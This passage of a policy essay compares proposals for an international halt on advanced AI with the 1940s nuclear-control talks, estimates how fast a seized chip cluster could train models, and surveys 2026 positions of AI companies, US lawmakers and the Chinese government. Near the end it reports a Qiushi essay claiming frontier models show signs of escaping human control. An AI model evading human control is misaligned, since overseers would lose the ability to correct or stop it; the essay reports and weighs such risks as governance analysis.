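The dispute over Baruch's veto suggests that this rule may matter less than it seems. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Council decided. MIRI's draft and *Superintelligence Strategy* both rely on the possibility of force. In the late 1940s several American generals and the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening it with war, before it had a bomb. Truman's government did neither,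 partly because the public was tired of war and the Soviet army could have overrun Europe. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons now, so a threat to bomb their data centres would be even less credible. It would be more credible against weaker countries, which are also easier to restrain by cutting off their supply of chips.

None of the four designs removes latency. MIRI's draft would leave chips running in monitored data centres so people could keep using existing AI. MIRI admits that a country could then break the agreement quickly, whereas destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay a new attempt by a decade or more.

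How much warning other countries would get depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs. Suppose a country seized a site with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. It could repeat GPT-4's training in about six days, which is less time than the IAEA estimates it would take to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts. The largest training run that Belfield thinks possible by 2030 is 10,000 times bigger than GPT-4's and would take the same site about 160 years. Nobody knows how much computing AGI would need, or whether the amount would fall between these two.

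Building the institutions may be the greatest difficulty. Belfield expects it to take years or decades, and would begin with national regulation and existing export controls. MIRI would start with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each country began tracking its own chips and research. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that AI could become dangerously capable as early as 2027 or 2028. MIRI estimates in its draft that if the United States and China stopped without making others stop, the next developer would catch up with them in a couple of years. If these estimates are right, even an early agreement between the two governments would leave little time to bring in everyone else.

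### Where governments and developers stand

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is not binding, but such tools would help fill the gaps in verification.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so his proposal falls far short of the decades-long pause that MIRI wants.

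Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules for their own benefit. Costly rules can keep out smaller competitors, but that has little bearing on whether the danger is real. The objection is also weaker against rules that apply only to the few companies able to train the largest models.

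Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and AI systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed the act, and even if it did, the act would be binding only as American law and could not stop a Chinese company.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September, is voluntary. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These promises cover how the companies manage risk but do not limit what they may build.

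In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human control, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and during the 1946 talks governments called for control of nuclear weapons while racing to build them. But a treaty would need Chinese leaders to share this fear, and the essay is some evidence that people close to them do.

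Two sets of binding rules are already in force. The European Union's AI law requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, though it relies on the developers' own figures for how much computing they used. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Neither bans AGI, and the export controls bind only one side of the agreement that MIRI proposes.
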